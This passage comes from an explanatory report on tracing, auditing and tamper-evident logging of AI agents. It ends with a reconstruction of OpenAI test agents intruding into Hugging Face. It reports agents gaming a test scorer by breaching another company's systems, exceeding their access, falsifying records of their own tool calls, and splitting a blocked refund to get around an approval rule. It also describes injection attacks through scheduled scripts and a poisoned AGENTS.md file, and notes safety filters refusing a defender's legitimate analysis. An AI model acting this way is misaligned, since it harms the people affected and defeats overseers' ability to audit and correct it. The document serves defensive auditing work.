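Parent-child links record which operation triggered which, but a risk owner may want to know on whose authority the agent acted. For example, the head of customer operations might tell the agent on Monday to refund everyone whose lamp broke in the July shipment. The agent works through the list in dozens of separate runs over three days and hands part of it to a second agent. Meanwhile, the finance team has told the same agent to reverse duplicate charges. Each run has its own trace, and no link connects Monday's runs to Wednesday's. If one of these runs refunds Marco, the head of customer operations cannot tell from the tree whether the refund came from her instruction or finance's, so she doesn't know whose instruction needs narrowing.

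*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) calls such an instruction a delegation, meaning a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. In the paper's formal model, a record consists of events, the causal links between them, and their attributes. If the attributes do not encode the delegation, two different assignments of events to delegations can produce the same record, so nobody can recover the true assignment from the record alone.

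The example given for this contains a mistake. It compares two ways of grouping six events from two traces: by trace, and by tool, where the file service Drive forms one group and everything else the other. But all three Drive events are in one trace and the other three events are in the second, so the two groupings are identical. Moving one Drive event to the other trace fixes the example. The proposition does not depend on the example, because the proof only needs the fact that a record which leaves out delegations stays the same however one assigns them.

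Put that way, the result is almost obvious, and how much it matters in practice depends on how often ordinary fields reveal the delegation anyway. At the shop, a conversation identifier or the login behind each payment would often reveal it. Mishra and Sharad expect session and task identifiers to fail when several agents open separate sessions, when retries create several sessions for one delegation, or when one agent passes authority to another and the identifier does not record where that authority came from. All three are plausible in the lamp example. The risk is much lower for a company with one agent that handles one request at a time.

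Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between the agent and its tools that attaches a delegation identifier to each call as it happens. Their information model keeps authority separate from cause and records when one delegation creates another, so a query about Monday's instruction would include the second agent's refunds. The model also translates each tool's operations into a few shared verbs (read, write, share and invoke) so that records from different systems can be compared. They acknowledge that a developer could put a delegation identifier into an ordinary OpenTelemetry trace, but object that OpenTelemetry has no rules for who may create one, and that a missing identifier could mean either that there was no delegation or that the data was lost.

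The gateway would not judge whether the person wanted an action. If hidden instructions in a web page tricked the agent into issuing a refund, the refund would still be recorded under the delegation in force at the time. Mishra and Sharad say explicitly that they attribute actions and do not infer intent.

### Actions outside the instrumented code

A gateway or a tracing library can only record operations that pass through it, but an agent that can run commands on a computer can leave behind something that runs later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to write a script and add it to the computer's hourly schedule. The agent exits, and an hour later the operating system's scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. An OpenTelemetry trace might include the tool call that wrote the script, but the scheduler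 is not part of the agent and emits no span.

AgentLoupe works below the application, in the kernel of the Linux operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel, so developers do not have to change the agent's code. It connects the later action to the model interaction in four steps:

1. AgentLoupe reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them, and gives each new prompt a numeric label.
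2. The process that sent the prompt carries the label, and any process it starts inherits it.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label with that file's identity in the kernel. Network connections can carry labels in a similar way.
4. A process that later opens or executes the file takes on the label, even if it has no connection to the agent and starts long after the agent has exited.

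In the scheduled attack, the script kept its label for the hour and passed it to the scheduler's process and then to the outgoing connection, which could therefore be traced to the model interaction that produced the script. Bao and colleagues also tested an attack across two sessions. In the first, the agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents load as guidance. In the second, an ordinary request triggered the instruction. AgentLoupe normally gives each new prompt a new label so that everything on the machine doesn't merge into one chain, so it linked the sessions by recording a cross-reference from the second session's label to the first's. Bao and colleagues argue that an earlier tool, AgentSight, would miss the links in both attacks because it matches events by process ancestry and closeness in time.

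In tests with the coding agent Claude Code, averaged over five runs of each task, monitoring increased completion time by 4.5 percent for studying a code repository, 7.7 percent for compiling a program and 8.0 percent for writing one. The reported average overhead is below 8 percent. These figures are rough because an agent takes a different number of turns each time. With monitoring on but label propagation off, compiling was 0.1 percent faster than with no monitoring.

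Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or misses related ones, and their only evidence is the two attacks. Some false links seem likely, because a process that opens a labelled file inherits the label whether or not it uses the contents. AgentLoupe also needs access to the machine where the agent runs, and it cannot follow an action onto someone else's machine. It would have recorded that the PocketOS agent's machine contacted Railway, but not the deletion, which took place on Railway's servers. Because AgentLoupe reads prompts before encryption and responses after decryption, a company that installs it collects the sensitive content that OpenTelemetry does not record by default.

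### Events and reasons

Some tracing software is designed to record the agent's reasons as well. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that records an agent's method calls, its contacts with databases and other outside systems, and what the paper calls its cognitive surface. To record the cognitive surface, the package searches the model's output for reasoning tags or fields such as "plan", and saves the text as a span in the same OpenTelemetry trace. The paper reports no experiments with the package. An engineer could find it convenient to see the text beside the call that followed, but the package can extract only what the provider returns. Greptime notes that version 1.41 of the conventions added the number of reasoning tokens to the recorded data. If the provider withholds the text, a trace could therefore show that the model produced 400 tokens of reasoning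 before it called `issue_refund`, but not what the reasoning was.

The cognitive surface records text that the model generated before it acted, which is one more event in the run, although AlSayyad and colleagues describe it as capturing the agent's internal deliberations. The attribute `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` can be misread in a similar way. In Maria's case its value would be `tool_calls`, which means only that the model stopped generating text in order to call a tool.

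If the shop had saved the full context of each model call, all arguments and results, the reasoning text, the delegation and the label of every process, the head of customer operations would know exactly what the model received and generated. She still could not tell whether the model produced 4417 because of the order of the list, a similar number in the instructions or chance in sampling, since the complete record would be consistent with all three. To distinguish between them, an engineer would have to run the model again with the list or the instructions changed.

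## What makes a record good enough for an audit

Auditors often ask whether the shop followed its own rules, a narrower question than why the model produced 4417. A record can show this, but an auditor was not there when the agent ran and has no reason to trust the shop's account. Audit evidence therefore has to meet a higher standard than a trace that engineers use to repair their own system.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for audit records. It calls a system auditable if the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Under this standard, an audit's verdict has five parts: the action, its circumstances, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on one property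 of the record, which the paper calls a dimension.

| Dimension | Main metric | How the shop's record could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the needed fields kept for each | It shows that `issue_refund` ran but not for which order |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the record, and how much is missing | It leaves out a refund attempt that the software blocked |
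| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide | It has no field for a manager's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started them | It names the agent but not the department that instructed it |
| Evidence integrity | A level from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) | An engineer could change 4417 to 4471 without leaving a trace |

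### Measuring a record

Two of the metrics apply directly to the refund trace:

action coverage = relevant actions with any entry / all relevant actions

record fidelity = average share of needed fields kept, over the recorded actions

A default OpenTelemetry trace of Maria's case contains all three tool calls, so its action coverage is 3/3. If an auditor needs the tool, time, arguments and result to reconstruct a call, the trace's fidelity is 0.5, because it records only the tool and the time.

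Action coverage is hard to measure because its denominator is the number of actions the agent actually took, including any missing from the log. The auditor needs a second source, such as the payment provider's ledger, to count the missing actions.

Lifecycle coverage matters most when an agent tries something more than once. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above 200 dollars, and another customer wants 340 dollars back for a broken table. The agent requests a 340-dollar refund, the software blocks the call, and the agent then issues two refunds of 170 dollars. A log of successful calls would contain only two ordinary refunds. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell a run that followed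 the rules from one that got around them.

If the table refund has four phases (lookup, blocked attempt, refunds, message to the customer) and the log omits the blocked attempt, lifecycle coverage is 3/4. Coverage would also be 3/4 if the log omitted only the message, but that omission matters much less, so an auditor should ask which phases are missing. An unrecorded phase also looks the same as one that never happened. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open but suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

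Responsibility attribution covers delegated authority and has a strict metric. If the chain of authority for a refund runs from the payment service through two agents to the head of customer operations, but the record identifies only the payment service and one agent, the refund counts as unattributed.

Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable if it meets a threshold on each of seven metrics. The thresholds depend on the deployment, and the paper gives no guidance on where to set them. None of the scheme's five dimensions covers the model's reasons for its choice.

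### Rules that a record cannot decide

For any rule a computer can check, Nian and colleagues allow three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record cannot decide. Let *F* be the set of fields the rule requires, and *R* all the fields that the record holds about the steps that bear on it. Their proposition is:

if some field is in *F* but not in *R*, the rule is undecidable

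The proof is one line because the paper defines a decision as requiring that *R* contain all of *F*. The result is not deep, as the paper acknowledges, but it means in practice that a company can log millions of events and still be unable to answer a simple question about them.

The shop requires a manager to approve every refund above 200 dollars before payment. To check this, an auditor needs the amount, the payment time, the approver, the approval time and something that links the approval to the refund. If the log has no approval field, the auditor cannot confirm that the rule was followed, even with the full conversation, every token count and every server response. The auditor cannot report a violation either, since a manager may have approved the refund by telephone.

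| Refund | What the record contains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 340 dollars | Manager approved this order and amount at 10:02; payment at 10:05 | Complied |
| 340 dollars | Payment at 10:05; a complete approval log with no matching approval | Violated |
| 340 dollars | Payment at 10:05; the approval log for that morning is lost | Undecidable |
| 89 dollars, to Marco | Amount and payment time only | Complied, since the rule covers only larger refunds |

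The last row does not quite fit the formal version, because the set of required fields, *F*, has to depend on the case. If *F* always includes the approver, the proposition makes the rule undecidable even for a shop that never refunds more than 100 dollars. Marco's refund also shows that an action can be wrong without breaking any approval rule. To catch it, the shop would need another rule, such as one requiring that the customer who complained own the refunded order, and a record that identifies both the customer who complained and the order's owner. Nian and colleagues restrict their scheme to mechanical rules like this one, which excludes rules such as "do not reveal anything that could identify the customer".

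An auditor usually has to judge a claim about many actions at once, such as "a manager approved every large refund in March". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends the scheme to such claims and finds that one large refund without an approval is enough to contradict the refund claim, provided the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence that no large refund is missing from the record. Zhao recommends that, before anyone looks at the data, the operator and auditor agree on which version of the rule applies, which period and records to use, and who writes those records.

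### What an approval record should contain

A logged click on "Approve" may prove very little. Zhao gives the invented example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's name, but the firm's authorization server, the system that issues permissions, had issued no permission for that recipient and attachment. The email violated the policy, although the user may well have wanted to send it. The confirmation was only the agent's own account of the approval, because the agent's own interface had written it.

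An approval is stronger evidence if it names the exact arguments it covers and if software checks it before the call runs. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a design in which each approval is a structured record that the software compares with the pending action immediately before execution. If a manager approves 340 dollars and the agent then submits 430, the software refuses the call. *Guarded Commits* explains that this check used to matter less because the person who approved a change to a program typically also held the credential needed to make it. An agent may hold the credential and can go ahead while the human is still reading.

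For the table refund, a useful approval record might look like this:

```
{ "approval": "ap-77",      "decision": "approved",
  "by": "manager_chen",     "time": "10:02:11",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "4502", "amount": 340.00},
  "policy": "large refunds, version 3",
  "shown_to_approver": "screen_8841",
  "valid_until": "10:32:11" }
```

The field `shown_to_approver` points to a saved copy of what was on the manager's screen, which helps an auditor distinguish a careless manager from one who had no chance of noticing a mistake. AEGIS, a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, pauses the agent on a high-risk call and shows a reviewer the tool's name, its full arguments and any warning signs (Yuan, Su and Zhao, *AEGIS*, 2026). For Marco's refund, a reviewer would have seen `issue_refund`, order 4417 and 89 dollars, none of which looks wrong. The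 mistake is visible only when the call is compared with Maria's name and the result of the order lookup. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

The record should also include refusals and timeouts. AEGIS times out if no reviewer responds within five minutes, and a refund sent after a timeout would point to a different fault from one a manager approved. Zhao notes that no record can show what the approver understood. People who confirm every call individually may also stop reading them, so Zhao prefers a single approval for a defined batch, which at the shop might be a list of forty order numbers and amounts. An auditor can still check each refund against the list.

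### How a hash chain works

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the record. The usual protection is a hash chain, which rests on a function such as SHA-256. This function turns any text into a 256-bit value called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

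h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>i</sub>)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th record, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A simple example is halo-record, an open-source Python package that Brian Kuan wrote for logging agents' actions. According to PyPI's *halo-record*, the software inserts the previous record's hash into each new record, puts the result into a standard form so that equal content always gives equal bytes, and computes its SHA-256 hash. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses 64 zeros in place of the previous hash.

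Suppose an engineer at the shop changes 4417 to 4471 in the record of Marco's refund. Anyone who recomputes that record's hash will see that it doesn't match the stored one. If the engineer replaces the stored hash too, the next record's hash won't match, because it was computed from the old hash. To hide the change, the engineer has to recompute every hash from the altered record to the end of the file.

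Unfortunately, that is easy for someone who controls the whole file, since the computation needs no secret. The engineer can also delete the refund entirely and join the remaining records together. With shortened, invented hashes:

```
original   lookup → a3f1    refund 4417 → 9c04    email → 77be
rebuilt    lookup → a3f1                          email → e52d
```

Both chains pass every check. A chain that the operator holds reveals edits only by people who cannot rebuild the rest of it, or to people who already have one of the later hashes. According to the package's PyPI page, such a chain proves that nothing was edited or reordered, but not that nothing is missing. The first claim is too strong, because an operator who can rebuild the chain after a deletion can do the same after an edit. A reader raised this objection in response to brian_kuan's *Show HN*, the post that introduced the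 package on the forum Hacker News.

Digital signatures help when the person tampering with a record does not have the signing key. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the record or its hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. AEGIS signs and chains each record, so an intruder who gets into the database without the key cannot produce a valid replacement. But if the shop holds the key, it can rebuild the chain and sign it again. Nian and colleagues give signed records their highest integrity level regardless of who holds the key, so an auditor should ask separately who holds it.

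### Witnesses and second records

An outside witness can expose a rebuilt chain. In halo-record, the witness periodically receives a checkpoint containing the number of records and the hash of the latest one, but not the records' contents. For the original chain above, it would hold "3 records, 77be". The rebuilt chain has two records and ends in e52d, which reveals the deletion. Adding an invented third record would not hide it, because the final hash would still differ. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that a witness the vendor runs itself proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Records written since the last checkpoint are also unprotected, so if the shop sends one checkpoint a day, up to a day's records can be changed without the witness exposing it.

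The witness only reveals the removal of records that existed at a checkpoint, although PyPI's description presents it as the answer to missing records in general. If the agent's software never logged Marco's refund, the chain, the signatures and the witness's values would all still be valid. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent issues two approved refunds and logs both. In the other, it also issues a third refund without approval and does not log it. The logs are identical, so no method that reads only the log can tell whether every refund was approved. The payment provider's ledger would differ between the two histories.

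*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on a real coding agent, aider. The study added a hash chain to aider's own record and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28. The study also kept a separate ledger, outside the scaffold, of all traffic with the model and all processes and file changes on the machine. Comparing the ledger with aider's record in both directions exposed every omission and every addition. In a later test on 84 runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records.

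Careful reading was much less effective. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one model detected 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. Another detected 85 percent but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the originals. Panels of three human annotators, deciding by majority vote, detected 37 percent of the alterations.

Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, the software rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason or one other left gaps in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The saved records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because of their ledger.

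The ledger was tested only on tasks of up to seven minutes, and the method depends on the honesty of whoever runs the ledger. The researchers could check that honesty for one model provider, whose stored copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. At the shop, the payment provider already keeps an independent record of refunds, and the email service may keep one of messages. The shop could compare both with the agent's log every night. No outside company records what the agent reads in the shop's own customer database, so the shop would need a gateway controlled by a different team for those lookups. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes that such recorders number their entries so that a lost entry leaves a visible gap, though this works only for actions that pass through the recorder.

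### How good the evidence for the proposal is

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of results, all from tools that they or their co-authors developed. They acknowledge that they have not done a complete audit of a deployed system on all five dimensions.

A scanner found 617 possible security weaknesses in six well-known open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These counts do not measure auditability, because a project may keep a complete log or none at all, whether or not it has such weaknesses. Nian and colleagues argue that projects which miss basic security are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit, which is plausible but indirect.

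Some of the 617 findings are probably also false alarms. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) reports that the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws in a test set, with 6 false positives, but real projects may be harder to scan accurately. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting classified 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide permissions.

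Dai and colleagues have more direct evidence. They searched sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. They used language models to read the source code and judge each framework, and a second vendor's model agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

Over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 95 percent of calls were delayed by 14.7 milliseconds or less. Users would not notice this, because a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Yuan and colleagues ran the test on a local installation, and their list of what they timed includes intercepting and checking the call but not signing or storing the record. A gateway across a network would take longer, and a human reviewer far longer. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that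 checking calls before they run is too slow. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* likewise reports that policy checks took less than a millisecond in its own tests.

The third result is a method for estimating which agent was responsible when the logs are gone. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a group slightly biases its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test on failed runs, with all the agents' names removed, it identified the agent responsible for the failure in only 21.5 to 24.5 percent of cases, but the alternatives did so in at most 4.2 percent.

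This would not have helped the shop much. The method works only if every agent used its key while generating the text, which requires control over how the model picks tokens. It can attribute text, but it cannot show whether a refund took place or anyone approved it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace, and that signing an old record protects it only from the moment of signing.

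### How long to keep the record

A customer may dispute a refund months later, so the shop needs to decide how long to keep its evidence. The model provider may have copies of the requests, the developer has the traces, and the payment company has its ledger. Each deletes data on its own schedule. Dai and colleagues could compare their ledger with the provider's copies only because the provider still had them. A shop that depends on a provider's copies should therefore check how long the provider keeps them, save the identifier of each request, and export what it needs before the copies are deleted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging and deployers, such as the shop, responsible for configuring it and protecting the logs. This division suits the problem fairly well because the deployer is more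 likely to know how long its customers have to complain.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) suggests basing retention periods on the deadlines for notifying insurers and bringing legal claims, and keeping only what an investigator would need to reconstruct a loss. The EU's AI Act adds record-keeping duties for some systems. Storing everything indefinitely is risky because the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to limit the personal data they hold and gives people a right to have it deleted in many circumstances. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organization because its logs contained too much information about deletion requests, according to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026).

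Hash chains make deletion harder. If Maria asks the shop to erase her data and the shop removes her records, the chain breaks just as it would if someone had tampered with it. One solution is to keep the personal data outside the chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that stores messages and arguments in encrypted columns and chains only their hashes, together with the decision on each call. After the retention period, the software clears the encrypted columns and adds an entry that records the clearing. The chain still verifies because the hashes have not changed.

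Hashing short or predictable data protects privacy less than it seems to. There are only 10,000 four-digit order numbers, so anyone could hash them all and find the one that matches. Mixing in a secret random value prevents this, as long as the shop deletes that value along with the data. The shop could instead encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request. Until the key is destroyed, it usually belongs to the company under audit, which can read everything, as *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out.

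If those fields remain after deletion, the auditor can still establish that the agent issued a refund at 10:05 and that a manager had approved it. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) notes that the auditor can then verify that inputs match their hashes but cannot reconstruct what the decision was about. For an agent, the lost material includes the context an engineer would need to replay the run. The shop could keep amounts, approvals and hashes for years and full contexts for a few months, except in disputed cases. Anyone who wants to test why the agent chose order 4417 would then have to start before the context is deleted.

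## Reconstructing 17,600 actions after the Hugging Face intrusion

A person can read the record of Marco's refund in a minute or two. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The record they left was far too long to read that way. Hugging Face had to work out what had happened before it knew whose agents were responsible, and the evidence was on machines belonging to at least three organizations.

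### Whose logs the timeline used

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July, reconstructs the intrusion in detail. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. The agents had worked from a code sandbox, a machine for running untrusted programs, which an outside party had set up and Hugging Face did not own. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while it was stopping the intrusion, and much of the timeline is based on them. The company worked out which commands the log entries stood for, then matched them with its own records of requests and of the machines that process datasets.

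The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents averaged 2.7 recorded actions a minute over that period. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions fell on 11 July, or more than five a minute.

Nobody knows the true total, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs. It deciphered most of the encrypted payloads (the code and data that the commands carried), but some remain unread. noze reports that a simple scan of the recovered logs found only 25 percent of the secrets, such as access keys, that decoding the traffic revealed. Replacing only the keys found by that scan would have left most of the exposed ones in use.

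A person reading one action a minute would need about 293 hours to read all 17,600. That is twelve days without a break, or nearly 37 eight-hour working days. Reading one cluster a minute would take about thirteen working days, but somebody would have to sort the actions into clusters first. Hugging Face published its first account three days after the last recorded action.

### Why Hugging Face ran its own model

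It met that schedule by using language models to analyze the log. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first account, describes analysis agents reviewing more than 17,000 recorded events. They built a timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading models hosted by other firms, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The analysis meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which are the same whether the sender wants to understand an attack or carry one out. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CNBC, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, that the filters "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking". noze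 identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. No outside provider could refuse the material, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. Keeping the data in-house would have mattered even if outside providers had accepted it, because a log full of working keys is dangerous to share. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. Such approval could also solve the refusal problem for other companies if they get it before an incident.

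### Checking a model's summary

A model can read the log in hours, but a person who cannot read the log also cannot easily tell whether the model read it correctly. The best account of this difficulty is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes a second investigation, in which outsiders spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the operator's records. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from the research group Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised to communicate.

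Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need more than eight years to read them all. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too long to check in full.

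Wijk and colleagues are frank about the result. Their analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the intrusion, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. Hugging Face's choice of GLM-5.2 at least avoided having a suspect analyse its own case. (Other experiments measure how often models find the faulty step in an agent's run.)

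Random sampling is one practical check. Suppose a reviewer picks 100 of Hugging Face's clusters at random, compares each with the raw log and finds no mistakes. If *p* is the share of wrong clusters, the chance of such a clean sample is about (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.0295

so the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 185 of the 6,280 clusters are wrong. A clean sample of 300 would lower that limit to about 62. This is good enough for a statement such as "most actions failed", but one wrong cluster could hide the only time an agent changed a customer's file. A reviewer should therefore check any claim that decides what the company does next against the log entries behind it. This is much easier if the model has to cite those entries for every statement.

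Sampling from the summary also cannot reveal what the summary leaves out, so the reviewer has to start from the raw records as well. Wijk and colleagues ran a similar check to see whether their set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but because most transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the transcripts contained only a little over 90 percent of it.

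In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their tool calls. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries, but a separately kept record helps verify important events. For example, if a model's account of an agent's actions includes a dataset download, Hugging Face's own request log should show it too.

### What the victim and the operator could each establish

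Hugging Face could find out which commands ran on its machines, which credentials the agents touched and what data they read. On 16 July it still did not know which model was behind the agents, or whose it was. OpenAI had the agents' instructions, their reasoning and the identity of the models, but did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

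Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, but there was no sign of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies the discovery of the credentials as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

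The shared credentials suggested a connection but didn't prove one, since two attackers can obtain the same leaked key. But Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account, and three matches were very unlikely to be a coincidence. In an ordinary trace, a common identifier would have linked the two companies' records automatically. Here, people had to compare their findings, and they did so only because someone at OpenAI asked about the keys.

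The public account changed as the records came together:

| Date in 2026 | Published by | Who acted | What they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent system running an unknown model | No motive given |
| 21 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | Solutions to a test |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | "The agent", in an OpenAI evaluation | Solutions to a test, as an inference |
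| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | About 700 agents, mostly running one internal research model | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked |

Hundreds of agents that share tools and credentials can probably look like a single attacker to the victim, and only OpenAI's transcripts could show that they were separate. The change from one agent to 700 also affects what needs fixing. An operator that believes one agent misbehaved may look for a fault in that run, whereas 700 cooperating agents point to a failure to keep runs apart.

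Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several smaller corrections. Hugging Face clarified that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the activity inside its own infrastructure lasted about two and a half. On 30 July, it also clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had played no part in OpenAI's evaluation. OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on other services. Dubach sees these dated corrections as a sign of sound reporting, and suggests labelling each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. The labels would suit most incident reports, because readers tend to remember the first version.

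Dubach also warns against reading too much into findings of "no evidence". Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its internal database in the records it examined, but that does not prove that no data left the company.

### How investigators inferred the motive

By the time Hugging Face published its timeline, it knew that the agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to that test or a related one. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. OpenAI (2026) had already described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

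The action log also contained evidence that the agents were not trying to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This is decent evidence because the setting is visible in each request and does not depend on what an agent said about itself. The dry runs are consistent with caution, but also with an agent finding out what it has permission to do, and Carreira mentions both.

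Wijk and colleagues revised the explanation of the agents' motive after reading their reasoning and messages. Many of the agents were already confident, correctly, that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they had little use for a legitimate solution. They hoped that records of other agents' attempts would show how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI used no such scorer.

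Both motives would lead an agent to the same datasets, so Hugging Face could hardly have inferred which one an agent had from its actions alone. The false belief about the scorer is even harder to infer from a list of commands. Knowing why the agents acted still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents that want to know how the scorer works, while removing the impossible tasks would take away a common reason to start looking for a way to cheat.

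The revised motive is still an inference. Written reasoning may not match what caused an action, and the analysis agents picked many of the passages that the investigators read. Wijk and colleagues worry that this selection made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The messages are somewhat stronger evidence than private reasoning. Agents used them to hand out hundreds of assignments about tricking a scorer, and other agents carried them out, so the evidence for a shared aim doesn't depend on one model's description of itself.

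### What to arrange before an incident

The online shop will probably never face an intrusion like this, but it could produce as many records. If its agent handles 2,000 conversations a day with three tool calls each, it makes more than 17,600 calls in three days. If the head of customer operations discovered that an unknown share of the refunds had gone to the wrong people, she would face much the same problem.

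She should find out now who holds each log and whether they have to hand it over. Hugging Face got its most useful evidence from someone else's machine during the response, which it could not have planned on. Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI's consent and started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They returned twice for more data and substantially revised their report. If the shop's contracts with its model provider and payment company do not mention investigations, she may also get only a selection of the logs, or none at all.

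Investigators also need to be able to match events across logs. The transcripts from OpenAI gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. A standard trace would have recorded a time for every call. Dubach recommends recording model actions, tool calls, logins and network events on one clock, and having a tested way to contact an affected outside company. At the shop, order numbers and payment references could link the agent's log to the payment company's ledger if both records include them.

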